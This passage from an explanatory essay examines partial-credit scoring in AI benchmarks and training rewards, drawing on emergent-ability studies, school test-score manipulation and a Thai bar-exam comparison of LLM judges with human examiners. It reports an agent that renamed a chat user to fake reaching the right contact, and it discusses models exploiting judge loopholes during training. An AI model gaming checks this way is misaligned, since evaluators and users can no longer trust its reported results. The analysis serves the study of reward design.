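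TheAgentCompany's formula gives developers a reason to work on tasks that an agent nearly finishes, because the last of four checkpoints adds five times as much to the score as any other. Scoring by the simple share of points earned gives them a reason to collect easy points across all tasks. There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 that developers do either.

Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous responses, before it released Llama 4. This is the clearest documented case of developers selecting models for a leaderboard, but it involves no partial credit. It shows that a company will try many versions against a score it can observe, but not that it would exploit a rubric.

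Researchers train models on medical rubrics and then report HealthBench scores. In the experiment described earlier, additive training raised one small model's coverage of HealthBench's criteria while its appropriateness fell by half. A developer who watched only coverage would have mistaken this for progress. But researchers designed the experiment to study this problem, so it shows that tuning could have this effect and isn't evidence that companies have tuned models this way.

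If agents were being tuned to collect partial credit, one sign would be that they earned more points on tasks they failed without finishing many more tasks. TheAgentCompany's results do not show this pattern. GPT-4o earned about 18 percent of the available points on tasks it did not finish, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the paper, earned about 26 percent. But Gemini also completed far more tasks, 30.3 percent compared with GPT-4o's 8.6 percent. The comparison is rough because the two models used different versions of OpenHands and failed different sets of tasks.

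Agents sometimes find shortcuts that developers did not intend. In one task from TheAgentCompany, an agent could not find the person it needed to contact on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to that person's name. A checkpoint that looked only for a message to someone with the right name would have given the agent credit.

### When all-or-nothing scores make progress look sudden

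In 2022, researchers reported that large language models had emergent abilities, which were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly at some larger size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring produces many of these jumps.

Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the other digits. The whole answer is right with probability *p*⁵, and the expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − *p*).

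| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole answer right (%) | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount at each step, but the share of fully correct answers rises by 5 percentage points in the first step and 26 in the last. A small test exaggerates the jump. A model that is right 0.3 percent of the time has about a three-in-four chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, and a zero would make it appear unable to do the task.

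Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers to multiplication and addition problems by the number of wrong digits. The same answers that had shown a sudden jump now showed steady improvement as the models grew. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on fully correct answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under only two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave full credit or none on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the Brier score to rescore LaMDA, a family of Google models, on such tasks, the jumps disappeared.

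*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) also reports that models scored close to zero on a Korean reasoning benchmark until they were trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and then improved sharply. In one part of the benchmark, the last step was a simple division, which models do not usually learn suddenly. The paper therefore suggests that errors had accumulated in earlier steps.

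Other jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models performed on two sets of multiple-choice questions over the course of training. Performance improved abruptly once a model's general prediction error fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score.

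*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticizes how Schaeffer and colleagues searched for jumps in scores. Their measure divides the total change in scores by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the total change is 85 points and the typical change is 10, so the result is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergent, although the last model scored 70 points higher than the one before it.

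In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation for sudden jumps in performance. They trained hundreds of small models of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden jump.

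Zhao and colleagues still found the split when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the model's worst error in each answer. They found a similar split in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its final layers and retraining it 80 times. In some runs, the model scored near zero on multiple-choice questions because it had not learned the answer format, while in others it scored at least 25 percent, the level of random guessing. These models were small or only partly retrained, so the results may not fully apply to the largest models.

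*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that the choice of score explains some, but not all, reported jumps in model performance. Partial credit therefore removes the jumps that scoring creates, but not those that occur when a model acquires a skill.

Partial credit can also make an important change look small. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right independently. Raising its chance of getting each step right from 90 to 99 percent adds nine percentage points to the average share of correct steps, but raises the share of tasks with no mistakes from 12 to 82 percent.

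### Pupils near the proficiency line

When a government judges schools by how many pupils score above a boundary, schools have a strong incentive to move pupils across it. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US law that took effect in 2002, held schools accountable for the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. Moving a pupil from far below the standard to just below it did not raise that share, just as an improvement within one tier of a tiered reward does not raise the reward.

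In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied the law's introduction in Chicago and a similar policy that the city's school district had adopted in 1996. They compared pupils who took a test after it began to count for schools with pupils who had taken it when little depended on it. They used earlier scores to see which kinds of pupils improved.

Reading and mathematics scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range. The pupils with the lowest earlier scores did not improve, and the evidence for the highest scorers was mixed. This fits the idea that schools concentrated on pupils who had a realistic chance of reaching the threshold. But test scores alone can't show how teachers spent their time, and a new curriculum that suited average pupils could produce a similar pattern.

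Ladd and Lauen (2010), in *Status versus Growth*, studied ten years of pupil records from North Carolina, where schools faced pressure both to get pupils over a proficiency line and to raise each pupil's score from year to year. Pupils below the line gained under both kinds of pressure, and there was little sign that schools neglected those far below it. But pressure to get pupils over the line lowered reading scores among higher-achieving pupils, while pressure to raise each pupil's score did not.

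A growth measure is closer to linear credit, because an improvement counts wherever a pupil starts. The North Carolina results support half of the expected pattern, which is that the pass mark gave schools less reason to help pupils who were already safely above it. Pupils far below the pass mark may have fared better than those in Chicago because North Carolina schools were judged on growth as well as the pass mark, or because the schools expected those pupils to pass in a later year.

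### Scores that cluster just above a pass mark

New York's Regents Examinations are high school exit exams with important cutoffs, including a pass mark of 65. For years, teachers graded exams from their own schools. Without interference, a 65 should have been about as common as a 64. According to Stanford Graduate School of Education, a 65 was five times as common in English and 14 times as common in history.

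In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) used the smooth shape of the distribution away from the cutoffs to estimate how many pupils would have received each score under honest grading. They concluded that teachers had inflated about 40 percent of the scores near the cutoffs. Among pupils close to a cutoff, high achievers were more likely to receive extra points. Low achievers still benefited more as a group, because more of them scored close to a cutoff.

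In 2011, New York stopped schools from regrading exams that had fallen just short. New York City later moved grading out of pupils' own schools, and the clustering disappeared. These changes helped the researchers measure how an inflated score affected a pupil, because they could compare changes for pupils near the cutoffs with changes for others.

In the published version of the study, Dee and colleagues estimate that inflating a score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. Their explanation is that the extra points kept some weaker pupils from dropping out, while stronger pupils moved on without mastering the basic material. The same number of extra points at a boundary can therefore help one pupil and harm another.

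Diamond and Persson (2016), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-Stakes Tests*, found that scores clustered above the grade thresholds in Sweden's national mathematics tests. Teachers tended to raise the scores of pupils who had done unusually badly on the day of the test. The researchers found no sign that teachers discriminated by gender or immigration status. Pupils who received the extra points later got better grades, were more likely to finish high school and start university, and earned more at age 23.

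The clustering shows that teachers changed scores, but not that the new scores were less accurate. A teacher who knows that a pupil usually does better may bring the grade closer to the pupil's ability. The later benefits do not settle this question, because a higher grade can encourage a pupil whether or not it is accurate.

### One answer scored 1, 7 and 8

Examiners with no reason to favour anyone can still disagree about what a partial-credit tier means. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave a mock Thai bar examination to 42 people preparing for the real exam and to eight language models. Each of three qualified examiners graded all the answers to one question, without knowing that any came from a model. All three then scored the same 15 answers, from five participants.

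The official rubric has eight tiers, based on whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct answer earns 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable, 5 or 6 if it is acceptable, 7 or 8 if it is good, and 9 or 10 if it is very good. A wrong answer with good reasoning earns 2 to 4 points, more than a correct answer with unusable reasoning.

One question was whether a company had to honour deals made in its name. A participant reached the right conclusions and discussed whether the other side had acted in good faith, but did not cite the section of the law that was decisive in the official answer. One examiner judged the reasoning unusable and gave 1 point, while the other two judged it good and gave 7 and 8. All three agreed that the conclusions were right. The rubric does not specify whether a missing citation moves an answer to a lower tier or only lowers its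 score within a tier.

The same examiner was much stricter on two other answers with the same omission, giving them 1 and 2 points where the others gave between 6 and 7. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.36 across all 15 answers and 0.73 without the three disputed ones. Most of the disagreement came from one gap in the rubric. The examiners might have found the gap if they had practised grading together beforehand, but they had not.

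The researchers also had 26 language models grade the 15 answers. On the three disputed ones, 22 models gave an average of at least 5 points and three gave between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, which averaged 2.3, graded almost as low as the strict examiner. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe the overall result as agreement with the majority of the examiners.

That majority consists of two people, and many of the models' scores did not quite match theirs. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave the first disputed answer 5.5 or 6 points, which put it in the tier for acceptable reasoning, where none of the examiners had placed it. The models' scores were closer to the lenient reading than to the strict one, but they look more like a compromise than a choice between the two.

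### Scales with an empty middle

Graders of the Putnam competition avoid some of these disputes by hardly using the middle of their scale. Each of the 12 problems is worth 10 points, but scores from 3 to 7 are very rare. The contest's stated policy is to give partial credit only for significant and substantial progress. In effect, graders first decide whether a solution is essentially complete, then give it 8 to 10 points if it is and 0 to 2 if it is not. Luong and colleagues' guideline for IMO-ProofBench has a similar gap between 1 and 6.

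Most Putnam contestants learn little from their scores about how they did, since the median total is often 0 or 1 out of 120. That matters less in a contest designed to identify the best entrants. The same scale would be a sparse training reward for an average contestant.

Where a scale has a usable middle, markers can rely on it too much. *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found that markers' scores tended toward the centre in England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds. The organizers monitored the marking, so an unsure marker had a reason to choose a score that could not be far wrong. The proof verifier in an earlier section had the same incentive to predict 0.5. The English study did not test whether this incentive caused the pattern, and markers may also avoid extreme scores out of caution or fairness.

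Language models can avoid the middle scores that people use. The three Thai examiners gave 20 of their 45 scores between 4 and 6.5, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every one of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. Its average of 4.8 on the three disputed answers looks moderate but comes from two scores of 3.5 and one of 7.5. If its scores had been used as rewards for these answers, they would have reduced the eight-tier rubric to two tiers. Designers can detect this by counting how often a judge gives each score.

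### What carries over to trained models

Small improvements earn no credit for Chicago's weakest pupils or on prompts that a model always fails, but both can go without improvement for different reasons. A school can choose to give its limited time to other pupils, whereas GRPO gets no signal from a group of tied responses. Credit for growth could change a school's priorities at once, but finer credit helps a model only if some of its responses are better than others and the judge can tell which.

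The Regents reforms are also a weaker precedent for replacing a language-model judge than they seem. The teachers who inflated scores knew where the cutoff was and wanted their pupils to pass, so moving the grading elsewhere removed the motive. A language-model judge usually has no such motive to remove, and the model being graded can exploit the new judge's errors too.

Training also searches for weaknesses much faster than people do. A school sees new exam results a few times a year, whereas one of the medical training runs described earlier scored more than 150,000 responses. Teachers can also choose not to use a loophole, or use it only for a pupil who had a bad day, but a training algorithm exploits any loophole it finds.

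The Thai study applies most directly to model training, because language models graded the same answers as the examiners under the same rubric. If one of the lenient models supplied the training reward, the model being trained could learn that it loses little by leaving out a decisive citation. Checking its answers with several other models would probably not reveal the problem, since nearly all the models in the study were lenient about the same omission. Someone would have to notice the gap in the rubric and decide how much the citation is worth.
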